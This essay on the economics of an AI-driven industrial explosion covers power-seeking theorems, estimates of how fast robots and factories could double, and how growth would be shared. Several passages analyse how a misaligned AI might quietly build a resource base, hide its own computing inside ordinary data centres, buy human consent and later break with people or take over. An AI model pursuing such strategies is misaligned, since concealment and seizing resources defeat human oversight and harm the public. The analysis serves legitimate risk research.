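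*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which actions are optimal for most goals, rather than for one fixed goal. It uses a standard machine learning model in which an agent moves between states that each give some reward. A goal is a list of these rewards, and an optimal policy is a rule for moving that collects the most reward. The agent may value later rewards less than earlier ones.

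Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch has a few states the agent can move among, and the right branch has an exact copy of this arrangement plus extra moves. Swapping the rewards of matching states turns any goal that favours the left into one that favours the right. The reverse doesn't always work, because some goals favour the right for its extra moves. So going right is optimal for more goals. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off have this structure, with being off as the left branch, where nothing more can happen.

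"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by the reward an optimal agent could expect on average across many goals. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever gets ½ on average. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets ⅔, so having the choice adds ⅙ to its average reward.

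The tendency vanishes if the agent cares only about the next step, because left and right are then equally likely to be best when rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution. It can also fail for a particular goal, since an agent that gets rewards only on the left will go left. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when power-seeking by AI might become a practical danger. Their theorems concern perfect planners, whereas developers train AI systems by trial and error towards goals that are far from random. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter that extends the theory to learned policies. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how far such theorems in general bear on the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe.

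Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory as an early example of agents with different aims converging on the same behaviour. Their own result is similar in that respect, but it is about keeping options open, which might mean holding money, avoiding the off switch or owning land, none of which adds a factory. The turnpike theorem is about production, and it picks out a specific mix of machines. An argument that a misaligned AI would favour an industrial boom needs both results, as well as a reason, which neither provides, to think the AI would do better by growing alongside people than by taking what they have.

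### From the theorem to the claim

The planner in the original theorem doesn't care what happens along the way, but people do, since they need to eat every year and many would like a better house before 2040. Khan and Piazza describe how economists soon moved from final stocks to a problem that Frank Ramsey had posed in 1928, in which a planner values consumption year by year. This problem also has turnpikes, but they differ from the original ones. In the basic version, without growing resources, the economy moves toward the stock of equipment that supports the highest lasting standard of living, and then stops growing.

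Even that result depends on patience. Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio showed in the 1980s that if a planner discounts the future heavily enough, almost any path can be the best one, including a chaotic one. So one can't simply put people in the place of the planner who wants shoes. For a while people and the AI both want many more machines, but the AI has no reason of its own to make the consumer goods. In the example of the self-copying machines, if people kept a fifth of the machines making things for them throughout, there would be about 120 machines for each original one at the switching date, instead of 403. ("How much of the growth would reach ordinary people?" deals with this trade-off.)

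A second gap is that no single planner runs the economy. Von Neumann's model partly fills it, because under his assumptions firms that chase profit at the model's prices end up using the processes that give the fastest growth. But he also assumes that owners reinvest everything beyond bare necessities. In 1980 Robert Becker proved, for a simple model, Ramsey's conjecture that when households differ in patience, the most patient ones eventually own all the capital. An AI that wanted nothing for itself until the end would be more patient than any household. If it could own property, or steer a company that did, it might accumulate much of the capital by ordinary saving. That would strengthen the one-process claim, since the AI would not have to wait for everyone else to adopt its plan.

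People and an AI might also be planning for different dates. In the machine example, someone who wants goods by year 5 should stop building machines after 3.57 years, when there are about 12. An AI with a 30-year horizon would want to keep building for another 25 years. Their interests coincide only until the earlier stopping date, after which the AI would be better off if people kept saving. Constant advice to invest more may not reveal a misaligned AI, because an honest adviser might well give the same advice when equipment can double in a year.

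Finally, impatience alone can leave some AI systems with no use for the turnpike. Suppose that an owner of self-copying machines has no end date but discounts future goods at a steady rate of more than 0.7 a year. A good next year is then worth less than half of one today to him, and he should never build a copy. The risk that someone will switch an AI off or replace it has the same effect as impatience (see "Would a misaligned AI wait for the build-out?" for how large that risk might be).

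Modest goals have a similar effect. An owner who wants fewer units than his existing machines can make in 1.43 years only delays himself by building more. Bostrom's AI that wants 32 paperclips would be an exception only if it cared about removing the last bit of doubt about its count. An AI whose only aim was a high score on its current task would have a horizon of hours. It might cheat on the task, but it would gain nothing from a power plant that opens in three years.

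## How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

A misaligned AI that let people build its resource base would depend on them until that base could run without them. The speed at which machines can make more machines therefore affects how long a boom could last before the AI could break with people. If the stock of machines doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. At the current pace of physical output, which doubles every few decades, even eightfold growth would take longer than most adults alive today will live.

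*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, is named after the very fast physical growth that could follow once machines can build more machines without human labour. It argues that the speed matters partly because AI systems could overthrow humanity sooner in a faster explosion, since many routes to a takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

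### Binder's estimate

Binder made the most detailed estimate by filling in von Neumann's growth equation with US government data. The data show what each of about 400 industries bought from the others in 2017, what equipment and buildings each one holds, and how quickly these wear out.

Then he replaces the workers. Every job needs computing, and physical jobs also need a robot body, which he prices at $30,000 because it uses much the same parts as a car. The robot works around the clock, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. He adopts an estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

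At these prices, the cost of machine labour hardly affects growth. With free labour, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year, and paying for the robots and computing lowers the rate to 0.56. Something that grows at a rate *g* doubles in 0.69/*g* years, so the doubling time rises only from about 14 months to 15. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would be just over two years. Growth is limited mainly by the supply of furnaces, presses, buildings and power lines.

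Robots could also work those furnaces and presses harder. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, and at that pace Binder's rate rises to 0.79. It falls to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years, when he assumes that buildings take six months to come into use, that equipment takes one month, and that poorer ore doubles the capital mining needs. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the economy would double in nine months. He expects an automated economy's doubling time to fall between nine months and 1.2 years.

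Delays slow growth more when growth is already fast. Suppose machines could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if new ones came into use immediately, but each one comes into use τ years after the economy has spent the resources on it. The growth rate *r* then satisfies *r* = 0.8*e*^(−*r*τ), because today's new machines come from the smaller economy of τ years ago. A delay of half a year lowers the rate to 0.59. A delay of two years lowers it to 0.38, at which the economy doubles every 22 months. With that two-year delay, making machines twice as productive would raise the rate only to 0.54. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so six months is possible for a large plant, but most factories take one to two years.

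Minerals are a small problem, since mining is only about 1% of US output. For copper, one of the harder cases, Binder estimates that an economy five times larger would mine ore half as rich as today's, using twice as much capital per tonne, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a more serious problem, because building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the reserves. If the economy switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, Binder expects its doubling time to be closer to two years than one.

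All of these rates assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes, so consumption would lower them. They also assume that technology stops improving once the robots exist, which makes them too low. Today's factories use a lot of machinery to save on expensive human labour. If labour were free, the production methods of 1947 would support more than twice the growth rate of those of 2017. Binder puts the doubling time at four to eight months if robot-run industries chose the methods that suited them best.

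The calculation assumes that machines can already do all the work, so it can't show when or whether that will happen. According to the forum post that shared Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder concedes that forecasts of slow growth may be right, but he thinks they amount to forecasts that full automation will not happen.

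### The first few years

Even if the robots were ready, today's economy would first have to shift towards the fast-growing mix of goods. Binder illustrates the delay with a simple model. Investors put a fraction *f* of national output *Y* into a separate automated sector every year, and that sector reinvests everything and grows at a rate *g*. After *t* years its capital is

*K* = (*fY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

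Suppose *g* is 0.6 and the economy needs three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. If investors put in 13% of output each year, about what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing, the automated sector matches the existing economy in about four and a half years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes twelve and a half. A determined company or small country could invest that much, and it would be only eight years behind an effort that used all American physical investment.

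In Binder's more realistic planner model, the 71 industries expand at very different speeds. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, while electricity and other utilities take years. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose machinery makes up 2% of the economy's output and needs a dollar of equipment for each dollar of yearly sales, while power makes up 3% and needs five dollars. Doubling machinery then costs 2% of a year's output, and doubling power costs 15%. Power really is the larger and more capital-intensive industry. Since almost everything uses electricity, the rest of the economy cannot grow far beyond the power supply.

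If new plants came into use immediately and ran at the emergency pace, electricity production would double in 2.4 years, double again in the next 1.4 years, and double a third time in another 1.1 years. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two. The second is faster because the economy has almost reached the turnpike by then. In the same model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

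### Before the robots and after them

Forethought divides the explosion into three stages, and people still do the physical work in the first. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could watch and advise them as they worked. Forethought estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs and took up manual work. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

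That figure is probably too high. In Binder's data, plants near the top of a typical manufacturing industry get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could supply, such as better management. Some of the rest comes from location and pricing, which advice through an earpiece would not change. A smaller gain would still matter to the one-process claim, because this stage could begin before anyone had built a capable robot. The AI would need people throughout this stage, but it would already be directing them, as in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*.

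In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and Forethought estimates the speed in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If they made nothing but more capital, they would double it in about two years, and factories that ran day and night under expert management would do so faster. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but building new factories in a hurry costs far more than renting space in old ones, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering then shortens it again.

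Both methods give a doubling time of roughly a year, although Forethought concludes more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take a few years. Forethought's agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

The third stage depends on robots becoming cheaper to make as experience accumulates. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles between one and ten times, and for the economy as a whole it takes about three doublings. Suppose the number of robots doubles in a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months, so the number of robots grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If this pattern continued forever, the number would become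 infinite after six years, so something else must eventually limit growth.

Forethought looks to biology for that limit. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so very small machines might do the same. Although these animals show that matter can copy itself that quickly, machines so small and fast might not be able to build a power station, so this stage is much more speculative than the others.

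### Counting real robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from what factories make now.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
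| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The figure for humanoids is the least reliable guide to the future. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing, since few can do useful work yet.

If robots could suddenly do most manual jobs, demand for them would jump, so Denain and Rivière looked at earlier jumps in demand. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, even with massive government funding. Across the most comparable cases, a shock raised the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar increase, output of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

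Building new factories would cause the first delay. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers, few enough that staffing would not delay production for long.

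Cameras, batteries and bearings for humanoid robots are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. A reducer is a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about three million a year of one type, the planetary reducer. Each humanoid needs six of these, so current output would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese firms are already expanding production.

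Binder checks his robot numbers against Epoch, citing 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 and doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Both figures appear in Epoch's report, but they are narrower than his use suggests. The 5 to 15 million is how many humanoids a year the supply of reducers could support if it grew ten- to thirtyfold after a demand shock. Allowing also for the time needed to build factories, Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The doubling times are for established kinds of robot, not humanoids.

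Epoch also counts yearly output, whereas Binder counts robots in existence. One way to compare them is to assume the shock comes at the end of 2027, when Epoch expects factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If output reached 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 and kept growing at the same pace, there would be about 14 to 28 million humanoids four years after the shock. Binder's 20 million is in the middle of that range. On the clearly achievable path there would be only 4 to 8 million.

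Binder's early robot count is therefore achievable only if things go well, at least by Epoch's standards. But Denain and Rivière assume that human managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build robots, which is the process Binder models. So their figures can't be used to check the hundreds of millions of robots he expects by the eighth year.

### Chips

Advanced chips may be the hardest product to produce in larger numbers, and they matter more to an AI than to the rest of the economy because the AI runs on them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. According to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, customers wait more than a year for delivery.

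In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at one of Samsung's American chip factories argues that AI could do little about such delays. A new factory takes two to four years to build. A silicon wafer then spends months passing through thousands of steps. Nobody can fully simulate how these steps affect one another, so engineers have to run real wafers, study the faulty chips, adjust the machines and try again. For the most advanced chips, this has usually taken one to two years. Robots would not help much with production, since the machines already do nearly everything except their own maintenance.

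The engineer guesses that AI doing all office work at ten times human speed, together with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip output from 14% a year to 17 or 18%. Output would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The engineer's reasons are more convincing than the estimate itself, which covers only the next two or three years. A factory started after such an AI arrived would barely have opened by then, so the estimate leaves out most of the capacity that AI might add.

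Binder replies that robots and chips make up a small part of an automated economy, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would not change its growth rate much. If factories take a long time to build, investors can start more at once. But his tables group ASML's machines with other kinds of machinery, so a shortage at a single company would not show up in them.

Binder's figure for computing is also very uncertain. On his central estimate, one server can control 30 robots at a time, so 20 million robots need about 700,000 servers. But this relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, the 20 million would need about 70 million servers, and chips would be the bottleneck. Binder thinks such a shortage would not last, because the cost of running an AI of any given ability has been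 falling quickly.

If chips did lag, the economy and the AI would grow at different speeds. Steel and power might double every year or two while AI chips doubled every four years, although better software would let more copies run on each chip. People could then have several prosperous years in which there were too few AI systems to run the economy without human workers.

### Tasks that resist automation

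The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect growth to speed up far more slowly. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, total output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another:

*Y* = (Σᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i*, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so if every task except one were done in infinite amounts, total output would equal the amount of that one task, the "weak link". If people still do the weak-link tasks and improve slowly, the economy improves slowly too.

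To study past automation, they asked an AI model to estimate which tasks each American industry had automated, a step they call "heroic". They found that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Most of the gain came from handing more tasks to rapidly improving machines, rather than from improving the machines already in use.

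In the model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the date marks when the model's last weak links disappear.

Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not hold the economy back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had worked on the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This holds even if the tasks must always be combined in fixed proportions. But it assumes that workers can switch tasks quickly, and an accountant would need time to retrain as a lithography technician.

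The two sides disagree more about timing than about weak links. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the past 70 years, so the last tasks are automated slowly. Binder asks what happens after AI can do any human job, and does not predict when that will be. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who attended a talk by Jones, notes in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that Jones and Tonetti's "Moore's Law Everywhere" case reaches growth of 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come sooner, and therefore growth of at least 30% by then.

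An economy in which people still do one task in 20 could become enormously richer, but an AI would depend on people until it had another way to get that task done. A few hard-to-automate tasks might therefore give people a long and prosperous period of relative safety. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because someone who breaks a single link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking could do great harm to the financial system long before it could run a factory.

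### Hands, repairs and know-how

Cotra and Lee disagree about how long it would take to automate the last tasks. Cotra forecasts better than even odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

Lee's main evidence is that useful robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company grew, but its robots did not become widespread. He thinks the likely reasons were repairs, human supervision and thin profits. Similarly, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations years before it was safe enough to use without a driver.

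He expects humanoids to be harder still. Human hands sense touch and apply the right force, and a human body lasts for decades and heals its cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying. So Cotra and Lee may both be right that AI will automate most work, while people still do the last 1% in awkward places, such as a crawl space or a mine in Chile.

Cotra thinks weak control software holds humanoids back more than their bodies do. She expects companies to train AI systems on chip workers' unwritten knowledge because doing so would be profitable. Faced with a new problem, a system could read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also expects AI to automate its own research first. In a Planned Obsolescence post on the stages of automation, she argues that the resulting systems would learn new skills, including robot control,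 from far less data. The main task then would be to deploy them in enough places and build enough machines for them to operate. In the post there that defined self-sufficient AI, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Epoch's figures suggest that manufacturing alone might not take that long. If the number of humanoids doubled every year after 2030, it would pass 100 million between seven and nine years after the demand shock, even on the slower path. Most of Lee's estimate must therefore come from repairs and reliability, or from the wait for a good enough robot.

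Lee and Cotra largely agree about what evidence would settle the matter. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots are. Lee would pay most attention to their cost and how easy they are to repair, and Cotra would also like a graph of how fast robotic hands are improving. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Output has been doubling every six months, but this is weak evidence against him as long as most buyers want the robots for research and marketing. Repeat orders from factories and warehouses would be much stronger evidence.

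## How much of the growth would reach ordinary people?

Even if robots became good and cheap enough for output to double every year or two, people would be richer only if some of that output was homes, meals, medicines and other things they use. An economy can grow very fast while making hardly any of these. The claim that economic growth and the build-out of the AI's resource base are one process therefore depends on what the new factories make and who gets it.

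### What a fast-growing economy makes

The products of a boom fall into three groups, according to who has a use for them.

| Product | What people get | What a misaligned AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to both: electricity, steel, chips, robots, machine tools | Some light and heat now, and more goods of every kind later | Equipment it could turn to its own goals |
| Mainly for people: homes, food, clinics, clothes | A better life now | Goodwill, and healthy workers while it still needs them |
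| Mainly for an AI: computing spent on its own plans, weapons that obey only it | Nothing, or harm | Direct progress towards its goals |

Goods can move between groups because they are sorted by how they are used. A data centre that answers patients' questions could also run copies of an AI that are working on their own plans, and the building would look the same. The AI could therefore get nearly everything it needed from the first group, so the third might stay small and hard to spot during the boom.

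Fast growth mostly enlarges the first group. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares today's American economy with one that grows as fast as possible. Construction, machinery, vehicles, electronics and the two metal industries make up about 10% of output today and would make up about 62% in the fast-growing economy. Machinery would go from 1.1% to 17.1%, while robot makers and data centres together would account for only about 2%. These shares are rough because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal.

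The lack of consumer goods in Binder's results follows from his assumption of zero consumption, which he made to find the fastest possible growth. He points out that the new industries could serve people later, since the same machines and materials could make homes as easily as factories, and robots could also cook, clean and drive. His demolition results show that turning homes into machine tools is much harder. An AI and a far-sighted citizen could therefore both favour building machine tools first.

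People might still want different buildings. Binder argued in an interview published by Forethought that a fast-growing economy favours cheap, disposable infrastructure. Suppose a shed costs half as much as a solid building but lasts ten years instead of fifty. If the savings are invested in machines that double every year, they will have grown about a thousandfold by the time the shed needs replacing. People who expect to live in a house for decades would not want it built that way. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also removes all equipment that exists only to serve human workers, presumably including canteens and staff car parks.

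### How much people would have to give up

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* caps the planner's savings rate and keeps consumption of every product at or above today's level. The results below assume that plants run at the emergency pace and that new ones take half a year to come into use.

| Largest share of output reinvested | Electricity supply doubles after | Electricity supply quadruples after |
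|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |

Saving more than about 70% of output hardly speeds up growth, because the industries that make machinery and metals can't expand any faster. Goods like food can't be turned into turbines, so people may as well consume them. Early on, half of output could go to people, and this would delay the first doubling by only two or three months and the second by about seven. Even if the country reinvested only a fifth of output, roughly as it does today, electricity supply would double in under six years, though that figure leaves out construction delays.

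Saving more also benefits people fairly soon. When the planner reinvests 60% to 80% of output, consumption overtakes that of the low savers within a few years and is far higher by the eighth year.

The first year or two could still be disappointing. Binder could not make consumption of everything grow from the start in his model, because several industries already sell consumers all the output they don't need for their own upkeep. He had to give the economy a year to build capacity first. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise early in the boom, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before. Construction workers would earn more, but families would pay more for work such as a new roof.

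A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed to another early harm. If money rushed into AI, interest rates might soar, and people who had lost well-paid jobs might be unable to refinance their debts. In Binder's model, a planner allocates steel and electricity, and there are no households with mortgages, so the model can't show how many people would lose out this way.

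### How much people would choose to save

In Ramsey's version of the planning problem, people who are not impatient should reinvest about 1/η of output, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which would mean reinvesting between half and nearly all of output. In Binder's illustration, which allows for some impatience, an economy that could grow at 0.59 a year reinvests a little over half of its output, so it grows at 0.32 a year and doubles about every 2.2 years.

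He doubts that any such formula can predict saving in such a fast-changing economy. Rivalry between countries would increase saving. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the output of the second after two years. Attractive new consumer goods would reduce saving, and so would fear of a catastrophe, because people who doubt they will live to use their savings have less reason to save. Public alarm about misaligned AI might therefore slow the build-out slightly even if no government acted on it.

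### Five years at two savings rates

The trade-off is easiest to see in a fully automated economy. Binder estimates that such an economy would double every 12 months if it reinvested everything and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Suppose output starts at 100 and people consume 80 of it, the same share as today.

| Time | Output if everything is reinvested | Output if half is reinvested | Consumption in the second case |
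|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 months | 317 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 months | 1,008 | 400 | 200 |
| 60 months | 3,200 | 800 | 400 |

After five years, output is 32 times larger in the first case and eight times larger in the second. People in the second case then consume 400, five times as much as now. In exchange, their consumption drops from 80 to 50 at the start and takes about 14 months to recover. Their economy is as large as the first was after three years, and this two-year lag grows to four years by year ten.

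The two doubling times are slightly inconsistent. Reinvesting half should halve the growth rate, which would lengthen a 12-month doubling time to 24 months. Binder's 20 months fits a full-speed doubling time of ten months, which he presumably rounded to a year. With either consistent pair, 12 and 24 or 10 and 20, the economy that reinvests half is two and a half years behind the full-speed economy after five years.

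A government could avoid the drop by holding consumption at 80 and reinvesting the rest. With a ten-month doubling time, the surplus would grow from 20 to 80 in 20 months. Output would then be 160, and people could start consuming half of it. They would get no richer for 20 months, and after five years they would consume four times as much as now instead of five times as much.

Either result would be an enormous gain for one country, but the whole world would take longer to reach abundance. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output.

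### Would a patient AI pay for consent?

A misaligned AI that wanted the largest possible resource base would lose resources to people's consumption. In the example, letting people have half of output leaves the base two years behind after five years. The AI would still gain by accepting this delay if human opposition would otherwise have held up the build-out for longer. While the AI depended on people, they could easily do that by refusing sites and permits, stopping work in chip factories or cutting off the power to data centres. Lee thought it might take decades to restart the chip industry without its workers, far longer than the two years lost by sharing output.

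The delay would matter more to an AI that expected people to find it out. If the chance of discovery were 5% a year, two extra years would lower its chance of reaching the end by about a tenth. (The section "Would a misaligned AI wait for the build-out?" compares this risk with the risks of acting early.)

The AI could also offer people less than half of output. When Binder's planner keeps consumption at today's level, the reinvested share passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. About a tenth of output would then keep everyone as well off as they are now, and about a fifth would make them twice as well off. Binder remarks that no real economy would freeze consumption for that long. But people tend to compare their lives with what they had a few years ago, so a steadily rising standard of living might satisfy them even while their share of output shrank.

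In some circumstances the AI would not have to offer people anything. Binder calls a reinvestment rate of one half "arguably conservative", since countries and companies that controlled the machines would reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. People might then support the boom out of fear of a rival, as in Shulman's account, and see much less of the prosperity. The AI's resource base would grow faster in that case, so the build-out depends less on prosperity than the one-process claim suggests.

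### Who would buy it all?

One popular objection is that growth like this would stop for lack of customers. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Reich (2026) writes that people in the AI business have no answer when he asks who will buy their products after AI has destroyed millions of jobs. Citrini Research published a scenario of a 2028 crisis in which the owners of computing power grow immensely rich while wages stagnate and workers stop spending.

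The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the worry with an imaginary island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to ten owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is now cheap. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

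Imas then puts numbers on it. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. If *m* is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of income, and *B* is the spending that does not depend on income, total output is

*Y* = *B*/(1 − *m*).

At first, workers receive 60% of income, so *m* is 0.62. With *B* at 38, output is 100. Automation then cuts workers' share to 5%, and *m* falls to 0.235. Even if lower prices raise *B* to 40, output drops to about 52. *B* would have to roughly double, to about 77, to keep output at 100.

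In this version, whatever the owners don't spend disappears instead of being invested. Albrecht (2026) makes this objection to Citrini's scenario in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. Every dollar of output is somebody's income, and if workers lose income, owners gain it. The owners consume some and save the rest, and their savings pay for new equipment.

Imas accepts that investment could fill the gap, and he adds it to a second version of his model. To keep output at 100, investment would have to exceed half of output, which he considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Without them, output falls to about 37. He concludes that growth will probably not turn negative, because that would require owners to lose interest in buying anything new and governments not to intervene.

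Imas finds investment implausible once it reaches half of output, the middle case in Binder's table. An economy in which robots build robots would have many more things to invest in, so this objection is strongest before machines can reproduce themselves, when a new factory is worth building only if there are customers for its goods.

Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, took a similar view of the danger. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas recalls Trammell telling him that the conditions for a collapse were very implausible. Imas says he replied that this was the point of his essay. Patel argued that people might tire of consumer goods, but they would hardly stop paying for data centres and chip factories in the middle of an AI boom. Trammell added that some rich people never seem to have enough capital and would continue to buy machines.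 He also noted that no supply chain yet runs without workers, so buying a machine still pays wages. Even for American computers and electronics, labour receives about half of the value once every earlier stage of production is counted.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had much the same argument. One asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Another compared the situation to landing on an alien planet and building automated factories, which could keep doubling whether or not the local animals wanted the product. The first reader said his question assumed that people stayed in control. The second replied that people in control might still run an arms race or rebuild the world to suit an ideology, and that neither has a natural limit. The first reader thought these were exceptions to how an economy normally develops.

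In a discussion under his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that spending on ambitious projects supports an economy as well as spending on films does, citing Jeff Bezos, who puts about $2 billion a year into his rocket company. AI systems could spend on projects in the same way. A commenter replied that it matters whether the money comes back. If every listed company announced that it would spend all its funds on rockets, banks and bondholders would write down what they were owed, and people would call it a collapse. The commenter has a point about ordinary markets, because investors pay for a robot factory only if they expect something it helps produce to eventually earn money.

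Machines could go on building machines without many consumers in two ways. Investors may expect to sell consumer goods later, in which case the growth eventually reaches people. Or somebody may want the machines for their own sake, such as a government in an arms race, a magnate who never has enough, or a misaligned AI. In that case growth can continue indefinitely without benefiting most people. The more plausible it is that growth can continue without customers, the less reason there is to expect that it must bring prosperity.

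Growth might also falter because people save too little. In *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, young people save part of their wages for old age. Longer-lasting software reduces the need for new programmers, so wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while the stock of physical capital shrinks by 65%. With a much higher savings rate, people end up permanently better off. If AI systems or very patient owners did the saving, they would remove this limit on growth, but they would also own what they saved.

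### Whose consumption?

The fivefold rise in consumption in the example is an average, and a few people could receive most of it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of advanced AI and finds that when machines can do more of the work, growth typically speeds up and workers' share of income falls. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end, with the descendants of the most patient investors owning nearly everything.

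Preventing this would take a relatively small share of output. In the example, output reaches 800 after five years of reinvesting half, and doubling today's consumption would take 160, a fifth of the total. The difficulty is getting those who control the machines to hand it over. Binder observes that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to keep governments accountable. A state that lived off automated factories would resemble one that lives off oil wells, whose rulers can ignore their people and often do. A government might therefore stop sharing the gains after people had consented to the build-out.

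Imas has the same concern about monthly payments from the state. In the interview with Patel, he said that people who depended on a cheque for their basic needs would be at the mercy of whoever held office. He would rather give them a share in the capital, for instance through a public investment fund like Alaska's. In his essay, Imas adds that people should not be able to sell these shares, because some would sell in an emergency or be swindled, and end up with neither wages nor capital.

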